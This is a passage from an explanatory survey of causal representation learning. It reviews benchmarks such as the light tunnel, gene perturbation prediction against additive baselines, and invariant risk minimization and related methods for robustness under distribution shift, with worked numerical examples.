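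Scores from different papers are not comparable. The hierarchical VAE scored 0.65 for changing age in faces in the 2024 benchmark, but 0.25 in the comparison by Vishnubhatla and colleagues, with the same four attributes. For changing gender, it scored 0.95 and 0.74, respectively.

### How the two approaches compare

Komanduri and colleagues point out that a method that has recovered hidden variables can also generate counterfactuals, by changing one of them and decoding the result. Such a method needs the same kind of assumption about its mechanisms as one that starts from labels, unless its data include before-and-after pairs. CausalVAE and the diffusion model of Zhu and colleagues fall between the two columns below.

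| | Causal representation learning | Counterfactual generation from known variables |
|---|---|---|
| What is given | Raw data, plus interventions, environments, paired observations or structural assumptions | Raw data, a label for every causal variable, and the causal graph |
| What the model learns | The hidden variables, often their causal graph, and the mixing function or its inverse | The mechanism of each labelled variable and the function from these variables to the image |
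| What theory guarantees | Under the assumptions of a particular theorem, the variables up to order and rescaling, or a weaker form of recovery; sometimes the graph | A unique counterfactual if the graph is right, no confounding remains unaccounted for, and the mechanisms meet conditions such as a fixed direction; most image models come without this guarantee |
| How it goes wrong | A learned variable mixes several causes or is only a noise term; the interventions are not of the assumed kind; there are too few samples | The graph is wrong or a cause is missing; the inferred noise is not the true noise; a realistic image shows the wrong outcome or a different person |

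## Tests on physical, simulated and biological data

For most real data, nobody knows the true values of the hidden variables. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) point out in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* that researchers therefore mostly test new methods on synthetic data that they generate to match the methods' assumptions. Gamella and colleagues see a conflict of interest in relying on such data alone.

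Simulations can still show whether a network trained on a finite sample comes close to the recovery that a theorem guarantees. In *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated data from the same equations that their model assumes. Adding a loss term that their theorem calls for raised the MCC from 0.81 to 0.86, which is still somewhat short of perfect recovery even though every assumption held. The simulation does not test whether living cells obey the equations.

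Rendered images are harder to learn from than random mixtures, but researchers must still choose the hidden variables and specify the causal graph, as Zhang, Wang and Gu did for their seesaw images. Rendered images also usually lack real camera noise.

### The light tunnel

Gamella and colleagues instead use a physical device, one of two introduced in *The Causal Chambers* (2024). It is a long box with a light source at one end, a camera, and two rotating polarizers between them. A computer sets the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two polarizers, and these five inputs serve as the hidden variables. The outputs are the camera images and readings from sensors for light, electric current and polarizer angle.

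The mixing is simple by the standards of this field. Pixel brightness rises roughly in proportion to the three light settings until the camera overexposes. The polarizers dim the light by a factor proportional to

$$\cos^2(\theta_1 - \theta_2) + \beta_0,$$

where $\beta_0$ is a positive constant, because crossed polarizers still let some light through. This factor depends only on the difference between the angles. Angles of 10 and 40 degrees dim the light exactly as much as angles of 50 and 80 degrees, so dimming alone could never reveal the two angles separately. However, the polarizer frames also reflect light into a halo around the edge of the image, and the halo shows where each polarizer stands. A small network trained with labels on 5,000 images predicted the five inputs on new images with an $R^2$ of 0.976, so the information is there.

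The images are also noisy. The light source flickers 2,000 times a second, the flicker interacts with the camera in complex ways, and the sensors add more noise. The polarizers change the strength of both kinds of noise, so the result isn't a clean image plus independent noise.

To find out how much this matters, Gamella and colleagues built a deterministic simulator that takes the same five inputs. It computes the sensor readings from physical formulas and generates the images with a small neural network trained on 108,900 real images. They then ran each method on both the real and the simulated data.

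They tested one method from each of three families: the contrastive method of Buchholz and colleagues, which uses interventions; the multi-view method of Yao, Xu and colleagues; and CITRIS, which uses time sequences with known intervention targets. They generated inputs to suit each method. For the contrastive method, the inputs followed a linear causal model with Gaussian noise, and they collected 10,000 images without intervention and another 10,000 for each input they intervened on. For CITRIS, they recorded a sequence of 100,000 steps in which green follows red, blue follows green, and the second polarizer moves towards or away from the first depending on whether blue is brighter than red.

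| Method and score | Real data | Simulated data |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive: MCC (higher is better) | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| Contrastive: errors in the graph (lower is better) | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CITRIS: $R^2$ between each input and its own latents (higher is better) | 0.092 | 0.120 |
| CITRIS: largest $R^2$ between an input and another input's latents (lower is better) | 0.620 | 0.636 |

The contrastive method did fairly well on the simulated images. Its graphs have as many arrows as the true one by construction, and a reversed arrow counts as two errors here, so a score of 2 means a single arrow was wrong. On the real images, it produced very different graphs from one random initialisation to the next. An MCC of 0.285 is about what a method would get by recovering one input perfectly and having correlations of 0.1 with the other four. Tuning didn't help much, and the average recovery score stayed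 between 0.18 and 0.36 across 54 combinations of training settings.

CITRIS failed on both kinds of data. The latents it assigned to an input contained almost no information about that input, while some contained a good deal about a different one. Training for twice as long and fixing the assignment of latents to inputs made no difference. However, Gamella and colleagues left out the step of the original procedure that uses the true latents to select the best model, because a user would not have them.

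The multi-view method had four views of each setting. The first was the image, which depends on all five inputs. The second combined the current with readings from light sensors that depend only on colour, and the other two were the readings of the two angle sensors. The method recovered the three colours, which the image and the second view share, even though different colour settings can give similar readings in the second view, which violates an assumption of the theorem. It failed to recover the one angle that the image shares with each angle sensor. For one configuration from the hyperparameter search, the $R^2$ was 0.81 for red, 0.71 for green and 0.88 for blue, but only 0.38 for each angle. Results on simulated data were about the same.

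### Wrong assumptions or failed training

A method with a valid theorem can still fail through what Gamella and colleagues call misspecification or optimisation failure. Misspecification means that the data violate the theorem's assumptions, so even the best fit may have the wrong latents, and a better theorem is needed. In an optimisation failure, the assumptions hold but training doesn't find the best fit, which calls for better engineering. Having too few samples can also cause a method to fail, and this can look like either problem.

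The inputs met each method's assumptions, so only the physical mixing could be misspecified, and the simulator replaces that part. The contrastive method works on the simulated images and fails on the real ones, which suggests fairly clearly that the mixing is the cause. Gamella and colleagues mainly blame the noise. They suggest that the method has to detect small changes in the latent distribution and may lack the statistical power to do so through a noisy camera. If so, a larger sample might recover some of the lost performance. The simulator also smooths away some of the fine reflections around the edge of the image, so the two data sets differ in more than noise.

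The other two methods fail on both data sets, so the simulator doesn't help separate the causes. Gamella and colleagues conclude that both kinds of failure are probably involved. For the multi-view method, optimisation seems the most likely cause. An angle sensor's reading is almost a linear function of the angle, so matching the image to that reading is close to ordinary supervised learning. The same image encoder predicted the angles with an $R^2$ of 0.993 when trained on them directly, so the images held enough information and the network had enough capacity. The encoders for the angle sensors learned correctly, and only the image encoder failed to recover the angles.

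The researchers acknowledge limits to the study. A computer program generated the causal relations among the five inputs, so the test covers assumptions about the mixing function but not about how real causes affect one another. The test is also one-sided, because success in the tunnel wouldn't guarantee success elsewhere. The researchers chose methods partly by whether working code was available, and they didn't try every possible architecture. The results therefore show how the methods perform as a practitioner would find them, rather than their best possible performance.

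The published version includes an erratum, written after discussions with Francesco Locatello, a co-author of the multi-view method, and his colleagues. It clarifies that the mixing is injective, so the methods' failures can't be attributed to different settings producing the same image. It also corrects a statement about the $R^2$ used to score the multi-view method, explaining that inputs outside the shared block need not score near zero because they are correlated with inputs inside it. In the setting quoted above, the representation of colour predicted the second polarizer's angle with an $R^2$ of 0.64. The erratum mentions no change to the scores.

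No later paper appears to report recovering all five inputs from the real images. *CIDER-FM* (2026) uses the same data set for a different task, predicting how the red light affects one sensor when the light settings are known and the polarizers are hidden. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the related problem of scoring a learned representation. It treats each learned variable as a measurement of a hidden cause, proposes a statistical test of whether the variable measures only the causes it should, and applies the test to simulations and to video from an ecological study.

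### Same causal constraint, different training task

*CausalVerse* (2025) also aims for realism, but with high-quality simulated images and video whose hidden variables are all recorded. Li and colleagues use it to study how much of a method's performance comes from its causal part. They divide a method into a task, such as reconstructing the input, and a constraint on the latents, in this case a context-dependent prior as in iVAE. They kept the constraint fixed and changed only the task.

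The video test shows a robot and has 57 latent dimensions, while the image test shows a ball on a slope and has seven. In the contrastive task, the model picks the matching item from a set of candidates. The match is the correct future in the video test and another altered version of the same picture in the image test. In masked reconstruction, the model fills in missing parts. Prototype learning groups the latents into clusters and trains the model to predict the cluster.

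| Training task | Video: MCC | Video: $R^2$ | Images: MCC | Images: $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| Reconstruction (the original task) | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.91 |
| Prototype learning | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| Masked reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.88 |

With the same causal constraint, the MCC on video ranges from 0.08 to 0.36 depending on the task. Published methods often differ in both task and constraint, so a gap of that size between two methods could come entirely from the task. Small changes to the task also affect the MCC, which was 0.57 for reconstructing a clean image from a corrupted one and 0.48 for plain reconstruction.

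The high $R^2$ and low MCC mean that the latents keep most of the information but don't separate it, even though the constraint is meant to do so. Even the best combination leaves the robot's variables badly mixed. These scores don't measure how much the constraint contributes, because every run includes it. Li and colleagues conclude that task and constraint should be designed together, but acknowledge that they have no theory of which tasks and constraints to combine.

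### Predicting the effects of gene perturbations

In biology the true latents are unknown, so researchers test a model's predictions instead. The standard data set comes from an experiment by Norman and colleagues (2019), who used CRISPR to raise the activity of one or two chosen genes in each cell and then measured the expression of the rest. Zhang, Squires and colleagues used 8,907 unperturbed cells and 99,590 perturbed ones from this data set, each described by the expression of 5,000 genes. The perturbations targeted 105 genes individually and 112 pairs of those genes. They trained their model only on unperturbed cells and cells with a single perturbation, then used it to predict gene expression for all 112 pairs.

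The model is a VAE with 105 causal latents, one for each targeted gene. It encodes an unperturbed cell, shifts the latent it has matched to the perturbation, passes the change through the learned graph, and decodes the result. Training compares the distribution of these generated cells with that of the perturbed ones. On the unseen pairs of perturbations, the average $R^2$ was 0.98 over all genes and 0.88 over the 20 genes whose expression changed most. For single perturbations, the figures were 0.99 and 0.95.

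An $R^2$ of 0.98 over all genes is not impressive, because a model that predicts no change at all can score higher. If the average expression of the 5,000 genes has a variance of 1 from gene to gene, and a perturbation moves 20 of the genes by one unit, such a model has a squared error of 20 against a total variation of 5,000, so its $R^2$ is 0.996. If the variance among the 20 affected genes is also 1, its $R^2$ on those genes alone is 0. The 0.88 is therefore more informative, but it should still be compared with a baseline.

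The obvious one is to add up the separate effects. If $y_0$ is the average expression in unperturbed cells, and $y_A$ and $y_B$ are the averages after perturbing gene $A$ or gene $B$, the additive prediction for the pair is

$$y_{AB} = y_A + y_B - y_0.$$

Zhang, Squires and colleagues give no such comparison in their main text. They suggest that the pairs their model gets wrong may be those whose effects aren't additive. If so, the model would succeed mostly where simple addition would also succeed.

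This baseline is also useful because average effects add exactly, whatever the causal graph, if the latents obey linear equations, the mixing is linear and each perturbation shifts one noise term. In the two-variable example, raising both age and disease by 1 changes the observations by $(3, 2) + (1, 1) = (4, 3)$. A model with two unrelated causes and no arrow between them makes the same prediction. Accurate predictions of the average effects of double perturbations are therefore evidence for a particular latent graph only to the extent that the system departs from this linear case.

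### Causal models against simple baselines

Jiang and colleagues do make the comparison on the same data. They argue that earlier causal models fail because the theory requires an intervention on every latent, whereas the experiments perturb only a few genes and leave most of the cell's activity unchanged. Their model, PerturbedVAE, has one block of latents for this background and another for whatever responds to the perturbation. An added loss term pulls the background latents of perturbed and unperturbed cells together. The theorem behind the model also requires a reference condition like the one in Liu and colleagues' weight-variant model, under which each responding latent's incoming causal weights are zero in some environment.

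| Predictor | Error on unseen double perturbations (RMSE) |
|---|---|
| *Comparison with other causal models (105 latents)* | |
| The pathway-based version of Zhang, Squires and colleagues' model | 0.848 |
| Zhang, Squires and colleagues' model | 0.608 |
| sVAE+ | 0.566 |
| SAMS-VAE | 0.463 |
| *Comparison with general-purpose predictors* | |
| Linear regression with a penalty (elastic net) | 0.493 |
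| Nearest neighbours | 0.489 |
| PerturbedVAE | 0.447 |
| *Comparison with the additive model* | |
| PerturbedVAE | 0.449 |
| Additive model | 0.442 |

PerturbedVAE had a lower error than the other causal models, the general-purpose predictors and four large pretrained models, whose errors ran from 0.498 to 0.613. The additive model, which learns no latents, did slightly better than PerturbedVAE. The three comparisons may be scored slightly differently. If the scores are comparable, three of the four earlier causal models do worse than nearest neighbours, including the pathway-based version from *Interpretable Causal Representation Learning for Biological Data in the Pathway Space* (2025).

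Jiang and colleagues defend PerturbedVAE by noting that its $R^2$ at the level of single cells is 0.984, while the additive model's is negative. But the additive model has the lower error, and if both measures pooled the same cells and genes, it would also have the higher $R^2$. The two measures must therefore aggregate the data differently, so the negative value is weak evidence against adding the effects. Jiang and colleagues also say, reasonably, that addition will fail where genes interact strongly, but an average over many pairs doesn't show whether PerturbedVAE does better on the strongly interacting pairs. $R^2$ also barely separates the methods here. The large pretrained model UCE scored 0.986 and nearest neighbours 0.984, although UCE's error was clearly higher.

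Other benchmarks have found simple baselines just as hard to beat, though mostly with models that aren't causal. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested five large pretrained models and two other deep networks on single and double perturbations, and none did better than the baselines. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) likewise report a simple method that outperforms the best deep networks. In *Systema*, which covers ten data sets, the baselines that perform comparably to established methods include the average over all perturbed cells. This average ignores which gene was perturbed, so much of what the usual scores measure must be common to all perturbations.

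*GPerturb*, a method based on Gaussian processes, matched the average responses to 131 two-gene perturbations better than SAMS-VAE, a model from the causal family. However, the review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* reports that pretrained models do better on some newer measures and describes the matter as undecided.

If prediction scores are weak evidence about the latent graph, the graph has to be checked against known biology. Zhang, Squires and colleagues reduced their model to seven groups of genes and kept the run with the fewest arrows. Its graph had arrows from the gene DUSP9 to MAPK1 and ETS2, which agree with the findings of Norman and colleagues. PerturbedVAE's graph also contains several known relations, such as the one between TP73 and CDKN1A, which together help to halt cell division. Jiang and colleagues say they don't intend this as a comprehensive validation.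 A graph over many genes is likely to contain some known relations by chance, so such matches mean little without a count of the wrong arrows.

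## Robustness under distribution shift

A causal model may be useful even if nobody can check its graph, provided it predicts well at a new hospital. Ordinary models often fail there because of distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it receives in use. The argument that causal variables would help has three premises: the target depends on its direct causes in the same way everywhere, the available data are enough to find those causes, and the shift is large enough that a model gains more than it loses by ignoring unstable features.

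Suppose a doctor wants to predict the severity of a lung disease, $Y$, from a patient's exposure to smoke, $C$, and a blood marker, $S$, that rises with the disease:

$$Y = C + N, \qquad S = Y + W.$$

The variables $C$, $N$ and $W$ are independent with mean zero. Both $C$ and $N$ have variance 1, and $W$, the error of the laboratory's test, has variance 0.25 at the training hospital. Predicting $Y$ from $C$ alone leaves the error $N$, so the mean squared error is 1 wherever the equation for $Y$ holds. The best predictor that also uses the marker is $0.2C + 0.8S$. Its error is $0.2N - 0.8W$, so its mean squared error is $0.04 + 0.64\operatorname{Var}W$.

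| Hospital | Error using $C$ alone | Error using $C$ and $S$ |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospital, $\operatorname{Var}W = 0.25$ | 1 | 0.2 |
| Noisier test, $\operatorname{Var}W = 1$ | 1 | 0.68 |
| Still noisier test, $\operatorname{Var}W = 1.5$ | 1 | 1 |
| Reversed marker, $S = -Y + W$, $\operatorname{Var}W = 0.25$ | 1 | 5.96 |

Researchers would call the marker a spurious feature, meaning one that predicts the target in training through a relation that can change elsewhere. The name is a little misleading, since the marker is a real effect of the disease. The variance of the test's noise has to grow sixfold before ignoring the marker gives a lower error. But if another laboratory reports the marker on an inverted scale, using it produces very large errors. Predicting from $C$ alone keeps the error at 1 however the marker changes, but at hospitals like the training one, that error is five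 times that of the predictor that uses the marker.

### Changes in how the target depends on its causes

The claim that $Y$ depends on $C$ in the same way everywhere applies the assumption of independent mechanisms to the target. Even if true, it only helps with the kinds of patient in the training data. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, an optimal classifier on the causal features remains optimal at every value of those features that occurs in training. This guarantee doesn't cover patients exposed to far more smoke than any in the training data.

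Slavutsky and Blei (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling*, describe a case where the claim is false. If hospitals use different criteria to diagnose pneumonia from a chest X-ray, two patients with identical lungs can receive different labels. In general, no representation of the X-ray can make the label independent of the hospital in this case.

In the smoking example, suppose each hospital adds its own constant to $Y$, with variance 1 across hospitals. The error from $C$ alone doubles to 2, but the error of $0.2C + 0.8S$ rises only from 0.2 to 0.24, because the marker responds to whatever changed $Y$. Using an effect of the target as a predictor can therefore protect against a change in the target's mechanism, and a model that uses only causes lacks this protection.

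Slavutsky and Blei model the hospital's influence instead of trying to remove it:

$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid x, \gamma_e] = \eta^{-1}\big(\beta^\top f(x) + \gamma_e\big), \qquad \gamma_e \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

All hospitals share the neural network $f$ and the weights $\beta$, while $\gamma_e$ is a shift specific to hospital $e$. For a yes-or-no label, $\eta^{-1}$ turns the sum into a probability. Training estimates $f$, $\beta$ and $\sigma$ together, and predictions for a new hospital average over the possible values of $\gamma_e$. The aim is a low average error over hospitals, not a low worst-case error. With a logistic function, averaging changes the predicted probabilities but never the predicted class, so any gain in accuracy must come from a better $f$.

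The model had to predict whether a molecule is active in a laboratory assay, in four separate tasks. Each environment was a group of molecules with the same core structure. The model was the most accurate on all four tasks. On one of them it scored 86.6%, compared with 64.9% for ordinary training and 72.8% for the best of the methods that seek an invariant representation.

These results may be less impressive than they look. On that task the accuracy was the same to three decimal places in every repetition, as it would be if the model always predicted the more common class. If the 86.6% accuracy is just the share of inactive molecules, predicting a 13.4% chance of activity for every molecule would give a Brier score (the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, where lower is better) of 0.116, compared with the model's 0.120. The main results include no such baseline. Slavutsky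 and Blei also report the highest accuracy on tissue images from unseen hospitals, where this objection may not apply.

### Finding the causes by comparing environments

For recorded variables, the classic method is invariant causal prediction, which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen proposed in 2016. For each subset of the features, it tests whether the target's conditional distribution given that subset is the same in all environments. It returns the features that appear in every subset that passes. Under suitable conditions, these features are all direct causes of the target.

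Suppose two hospitals differ only in the noise of the blood test. The distribution of $Y$ given $C$ is the same at both, so $C$ passes. The marker fails, whether alone or together with $C$. But the empty set also passes, because the overall distribution of $Y$ is the same at both hospitals. No feature belongs to the empty set, so the method returns nothing. If exposure to smoke also varies more at one hospital than at the other, the empty set fails and the method returns $C$. The drawback of this caution is that the method often returns no features or only a few of the causes, as Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues note in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026).

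An X-ray has no recorded features to choose from, so Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) proposed learning them, in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. Their method, IRM, looks for a representation $\phi$ on which a single predictor $w$ is the best choice in every environment at once:

$$\min_{\phi,\, w} \sum_e R_e(w \circ \phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R_e(\bar w \circ \phi) \ \text{ for every } e,$$

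where $R_e$ is the average error in environment $e$. The intention is that features with an unstable relation to the target will violate the constraint, because the best weight on them differs between environments. Solving this problem exactly is impractical, so the usual version fixes $w$ at 1 and adds a penalty:

$$\min_\phi \sum_e \Big[ R_e(\phi) + \lambda \,\big\| \nabla_{w}\, R_e(w \cdot \phi)\big|_{w = 1} \big\|^2 \Big].$$

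The gradient shows whether rescaling the model's output would reduce the error in that environment.

In the smoking example, let the two training hospitals have $\operatorname{Var}W = 0.25$ and $\operatorname{Var}W = 1$. Ordinary training on the pooled data gives a weight of 0.62 to the marker and 0.38 to $C$. The gradient is then $-0.28$ at the first hospital and $+0.28$ at the second, so a larger output would reduce the loss at the first and a smaller output would reduce it at the second. These gradients cancel in ordinary training, but the penalty uses their squares, which add up. Among linear predictors, only $C$ itself and the useless prediction of zero have no penalty at either hospital.

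Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on Colored MNIST, where the task is to separate low handwritten digits from high ones and a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong. The colour agrees with the label in 90% of images in one training environment and 80% in the other, but in only 10% of test images. IRM reached 66.9% accuracy on the test images, while ordinary training reached 17.1%. A model trained without the colours reached about 73%.

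*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows that IRM can easily fail. In its model, the label influences both stable and spurious features, and the averages of the spurious features differ between environments. If everything is linear, IRM needs more environments than there are spurious dimensions. Otherwise, some predictor that uses the spurious features satisfies the IRM constraint and has a lower training error than the best invariant predictor.

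Adding a second marker to the smoking example shows why. Suppose the two markers have noise variances of 0.25 and 1 at one hospital, and 1 and 0.25 at the other. Each marker is unstable, but their average has a noise variance of $1.25/4 \approx 0.31$ at both hospitals. A predictor that gives this average a weight of 0.76 and $C$ a weight of 0.24 is optimal at both, so it satisfies the IRM constraint exactly. IRM selects it over $C$ alone because its error is 0.24 rather than 1. At a third hospital where both markers have a noise variance of 4, its error is 1.22.

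For nonlinear networks, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that ignores the spurious features on nearly all the training data but relies on them elsewhere. Its IRM penalty is close to zero, but at a hospital that differs enough from the training hospitals, it behaves just like a model from ordinary training. IRM can therefore fail under the large shifts it was designed for.

### Different causal structures require different invariances

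IRM looks for features given which the target has the same distribution everywhere. This makes sense if the features cause the target, but often the target causes the features. Suppose a sign on an X-ray appears in 90% of patients with a disease and 10% of those without it, at every hospital. At a hospital where half the patients have the disease, a patient with the sign has it with probability 0.9. At one where a tenth of them have it, the probability is

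$$\frac{0.9 \cdot 0.1}{0.9 \cdot 0.1 + 0.1 \cdot 0.9} = 0.5.$$

The probability of disease given the sign has changed, although the biology is the same and the distribution of the sign given the disease is stable. IRM's condition therefore fails even though the sign is a good feature.

Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, distinguish three structures, each with its own condition on the representation $\phi(X)$.

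| Structure | Clinical example | Condition on $\phi(X)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal: the target causes the features | Symptoms | Independent of the environment, given the target |
| Confounded descendant: the features cause the target, and a hidden factor influences the features | Biomarkers that share a genetic cause with the diagnosis | The target is independent of the environment, given $\phi(X)$ |
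| Confounded outcome: a hidden factor influences both the target and some of its effects | Vital signs that respond to the disease and to unrecorded severity | Independent of the environment |

Enforcing the wrong condition can remove useful features. If exposure to smoke varies more at one hospital than at another, $C$ meets the condition for causes but violates the other two. The X-ray sign meets the anti-causal condition but not the other two, because prevalence affects how often it appears.

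Behnam and Wang's method, SaCRL, therefore chooses the condition during training. It measures how strongly the current representation violates each one, using a kernel-based measure of dependence, and gives condition $k$ the weight

$$\alpha_k = \frac{e^{-\beta V_k}}{\sum_j e^{-\beta V_j}},$$

where $V_k$ is the violation and $\beta$ increases during training. The penalty thus concentrates on the condition that the representation comes closest to meeting. A constant representation would meet the anti-causal condition perfectly, so the prediction error also has to be in the objective. With 5,000 simulated samples, the method chose the right structure in at least 95% of runs. On data from published causal networks it was right in 75% to 95% of runs.

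Behnam and Wang's results on their own version of Colored MNIST are weak support for the theory. SaCRL scored 45.2% on the test images, ordinary training 27.2% and IRM 21.3%. Since there are two classes, guessing would have scored 50%. Behnam and Wang say IRM did badly because it enforces the condition for the wrong structure. But the environments in this test differ only in how colour relates to the label, so a representation of the digit's shape meets all three conditions. IRM's condition therefore doesn't exclude the right answer, and a failure of training seems a better explanation for its low score. CIRCE, which enforces the anti-causal condition they consider correct, scored only 10.3%.

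### Evidence from benchmarks

Domain generalisation is the task of predicting in an environment that supplied no training data. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) introduced DomainBed, a suite of seven image data sets, and used it to compare many methods for this task. Each method was repeatedly trained on all but one environment and tested on the one left out. With the same network and equal tuning, no method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average.

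The comparison also showed that results depend on how researchers choose a model's settings. On Colored MNIST, averaged over its three environments, IRM and ordinary training both scored about 52% when the settings were chosen using the training environments. IRM did better, at about 68% compared with about 58%, only when the researchers chose the settings by accuracy on the test environment, which a user wouldn't know.

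Average accuracy may be the wrong measure for methods that aim to limit the worst case. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes a method that separates causal from anti-causal mechanisms. The paper reports that the method's average accuracy was only competitive, but its accuracy in the worst environment was higher than that of every baseline. It also reports that conditional independence tests were better than validation accuracy for choosing a model.

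These methods may have failed to find the causes. *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) instead tests causes chosen by hand, using 16 prediction tasks on tabular data about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, Nastl and Hardt selected the features that plausibly influence the target, trained models in some domains and tested them in others. In every task, models that used all the features were more accurate than models restricted to the selected causes, both in the training domains and in the new ones.

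That alone would fit the smoking example, where ignoring the marker helps only after a large shift. More surprisingly, the causal models lost at least as much accuracy as the others when they moved to a new domain. In the example, the error when predicting from $C$ alone never changes, so at least one of the example's premises must have failed in these data. The tables may have lacked important causes, or the targets' own mechanisms may have differed between domains. Nastl and Hardt may also have misjudged which features were causal, but their conclusion held when they changed that classification. They also tried algorithms that search for causes automatically, which either failed to run or did no better than selection by hand.

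Behnam and Wang report better results for SaCRL on three of the DomainBed data sets.

| Average accuracy in unseen domains (%) | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.2 | 74.3 | 56.5 |
| IRM | 62.2 | 74.5 | 56.1 |
| SaCRL | 64.3 | 78.7 | 59.6 |

The gains over the best baseline are 2.1 to 4.2 points, but Behnam and Wang chose the penalty weight by accuracy on the test domain. They also froze the pretrained image network and trained only the layers on top of it. In the one case where they trained the whole network, SaCRL scored 95.0%, ordinary training 95.1% and IRM 95.2%. That case used photographs, which were easy for every method, so it shows little about performance on drawings or sketches. It is also unclear whether the gains come from finding the causal structure. On PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, statistical tests rejected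 all three conditions whichever domain was left out. The method chose the anti-causal structure for some left-out domains and the confounded-descendant structure for others.

Hardly any of this evidence concerns recovered latent variables. Invariant causal prediction and the study by Nastl and Hardt select among recorded features. IRM, TCRI and SaCRL constrain the features a network learns, without any guarantee that each feature corresponds to one hidden cause. Slavutsky and Blei's model doesn't separate latents either. An exception is *Invariant Causal Representation Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2021), which uses a model related to iVAE to recover latents and then looks for the target's direct causes among them. It reports higher accuracy than IRM and other baselines, but the benchmarks have no ground truth for the latents, so the accuracy doesn't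 show that the method recovered them. Recovery can't be assumed, since methods often fail to recover latents even from a simple physical device.

### When a few labels from the new environment are available

A new hospital can often diagnose a handful of patients before it relies on a model. Kostin and colleagues ask when causal knowledge still helps once the hospital has these diagnoses. They study linear regression on recorded features, with many labelled cases from a source hospital and a few from the target hospital.

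In the worked example, $Y$ is the sum of two causes, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and noise. $Y$ has two effects, $X_3 = Y + U_3$ and $X_4 = Y + U_4$, and every noise term has variance 1. At the target hospital, the equations for $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ each gain a constant $t$, while the equation for $X_4$ stays the same.

| Features in the model | Error at the target hospital |
|---|---|
| Both causes | $1$ |
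| Both causes and the stable effect $X_4$ | $1/2$ |
| All four features | $1/3 + t^2/9$ |

Adding the stable effect to the causes halves the error at no risk, so the causes alone are never the best choice. The model with all four features is better still when $t$ is below about 1.22, and better than the causes alone until $t$ reaches about 2.45.

In the same example, suppose the training environments aren't diverse enough because the two source hospitals differ only in the mean of $X_1$. Invariant causal prediction then returns $X_1$ alone, which is only one of the causes. At every $t$, a model that uses only $X_1$ has error $2 + t^2$, which is higher than the error with all four features. IRM gives the same model as ordinary training, because the relations between the features and the target are the same in both source hospitals.

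Labels from the target hospital can help choose among such models. Kostin and colleagues train one model on the source data for each set of features that might be stable.

1. It uses half of the target cases to fit a separate model, and discards source models whose predictions are too far from that model's. If none remain, it returns the model trained on the target cases.
2. It uses the other half to combine the remaining models into an aggregate predictor.
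3. It discards models whose predictions are too far from the aggregate, and repeats the last two steps until the set stops changing or no model is left.

How many target cases this takes depends on the margin $\Delta$, the difference in target error between the best candidate and the others. With enough source data and a very accurate best candidate, about

$$n \gtrsim \frac{\log |\mathcal{I}|}{\Delta}$$

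target cases are enough to match that candidate, where $|\mathcal{I}|$ is the number of candidates. There is also a minimum that grows slightly faster than the number of features, but it doesn't depend on how accurate the final model has to be. A model trained only on target cases needs ten times as many of them to reduce its excess error tenfold. Kostin and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound for two candidates. With fewer than a constant times $1/\Delta$ cases, no algorithm can reliably avoid an excess error of order $\Delta$, even with unlimited source data.

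Larger shifts are easier to detect because they increase the margin between the model with all features and the best stable one. In the example, this margin is $t^2/9 - 1/6$, which is 0.083 at $t = 1.5$ and 0.83 at $t = 3$, so the larger shift takes about a tenth as many labels to detect. When the margin is small, choosing the wrong model does little harm.

Simulations of this example with four or eight target cases suggest that causal knowledge is most useful for shifts of medium size. With small shifts, the procedure chose the model with all features whether it was given the causal graph or considered every subset of features. With large shifts, it rejected the unstable models even without causal knowledge. With medium shifts, four cases were too few to eliminate the bad candidates, and the error generally rose with the number of candidates. With eight cases, the difference was much smaller.

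Kostin and colleagues also tested the procedure on sensor readings from the light tunnel, with three source environments and a target environment that had a strong intervention. The model trained on all the source data had the highest error. Invariant causal prediction did better, and the new procedure had a low error with few target cases. In a test on the expression of ten genes, invariant causal prediction accepted no set of features, so the researchers gave their procedure all 512 subsets of the nine predictors. Any success in that test is therefore evidence for their way of choosing models, but not for the value of causal knowledge.

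### Training and testing with counterfactual images

When the unstable variable is labeled, a generator can change it directly. For example, it can generate versions of a patient's scan as if they came from different scanners. Training a classifier on these versions, all with the same diagnosis, should teach it to ignore the scanner.

To apply counterfactual training to the smoking example, suppose we replace the marker in half of the training cases with a random value of the same variance, unrelated to the patient, and keep $Y$ as it was. The best predictor is now $0.875C + 0.25S$. Its error on unaltered cases from the training hospital rises from 0.2 to 0.59, but its error when the marker is reversed falls from 5.96 to 1.72. If we replaced the marker in every case, the best predictor would be $C$ alone. Counterfactual training therefore involves the same trade-off as selecting causes, but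 the share of altered cases controls how much the predictor relies on the marker.

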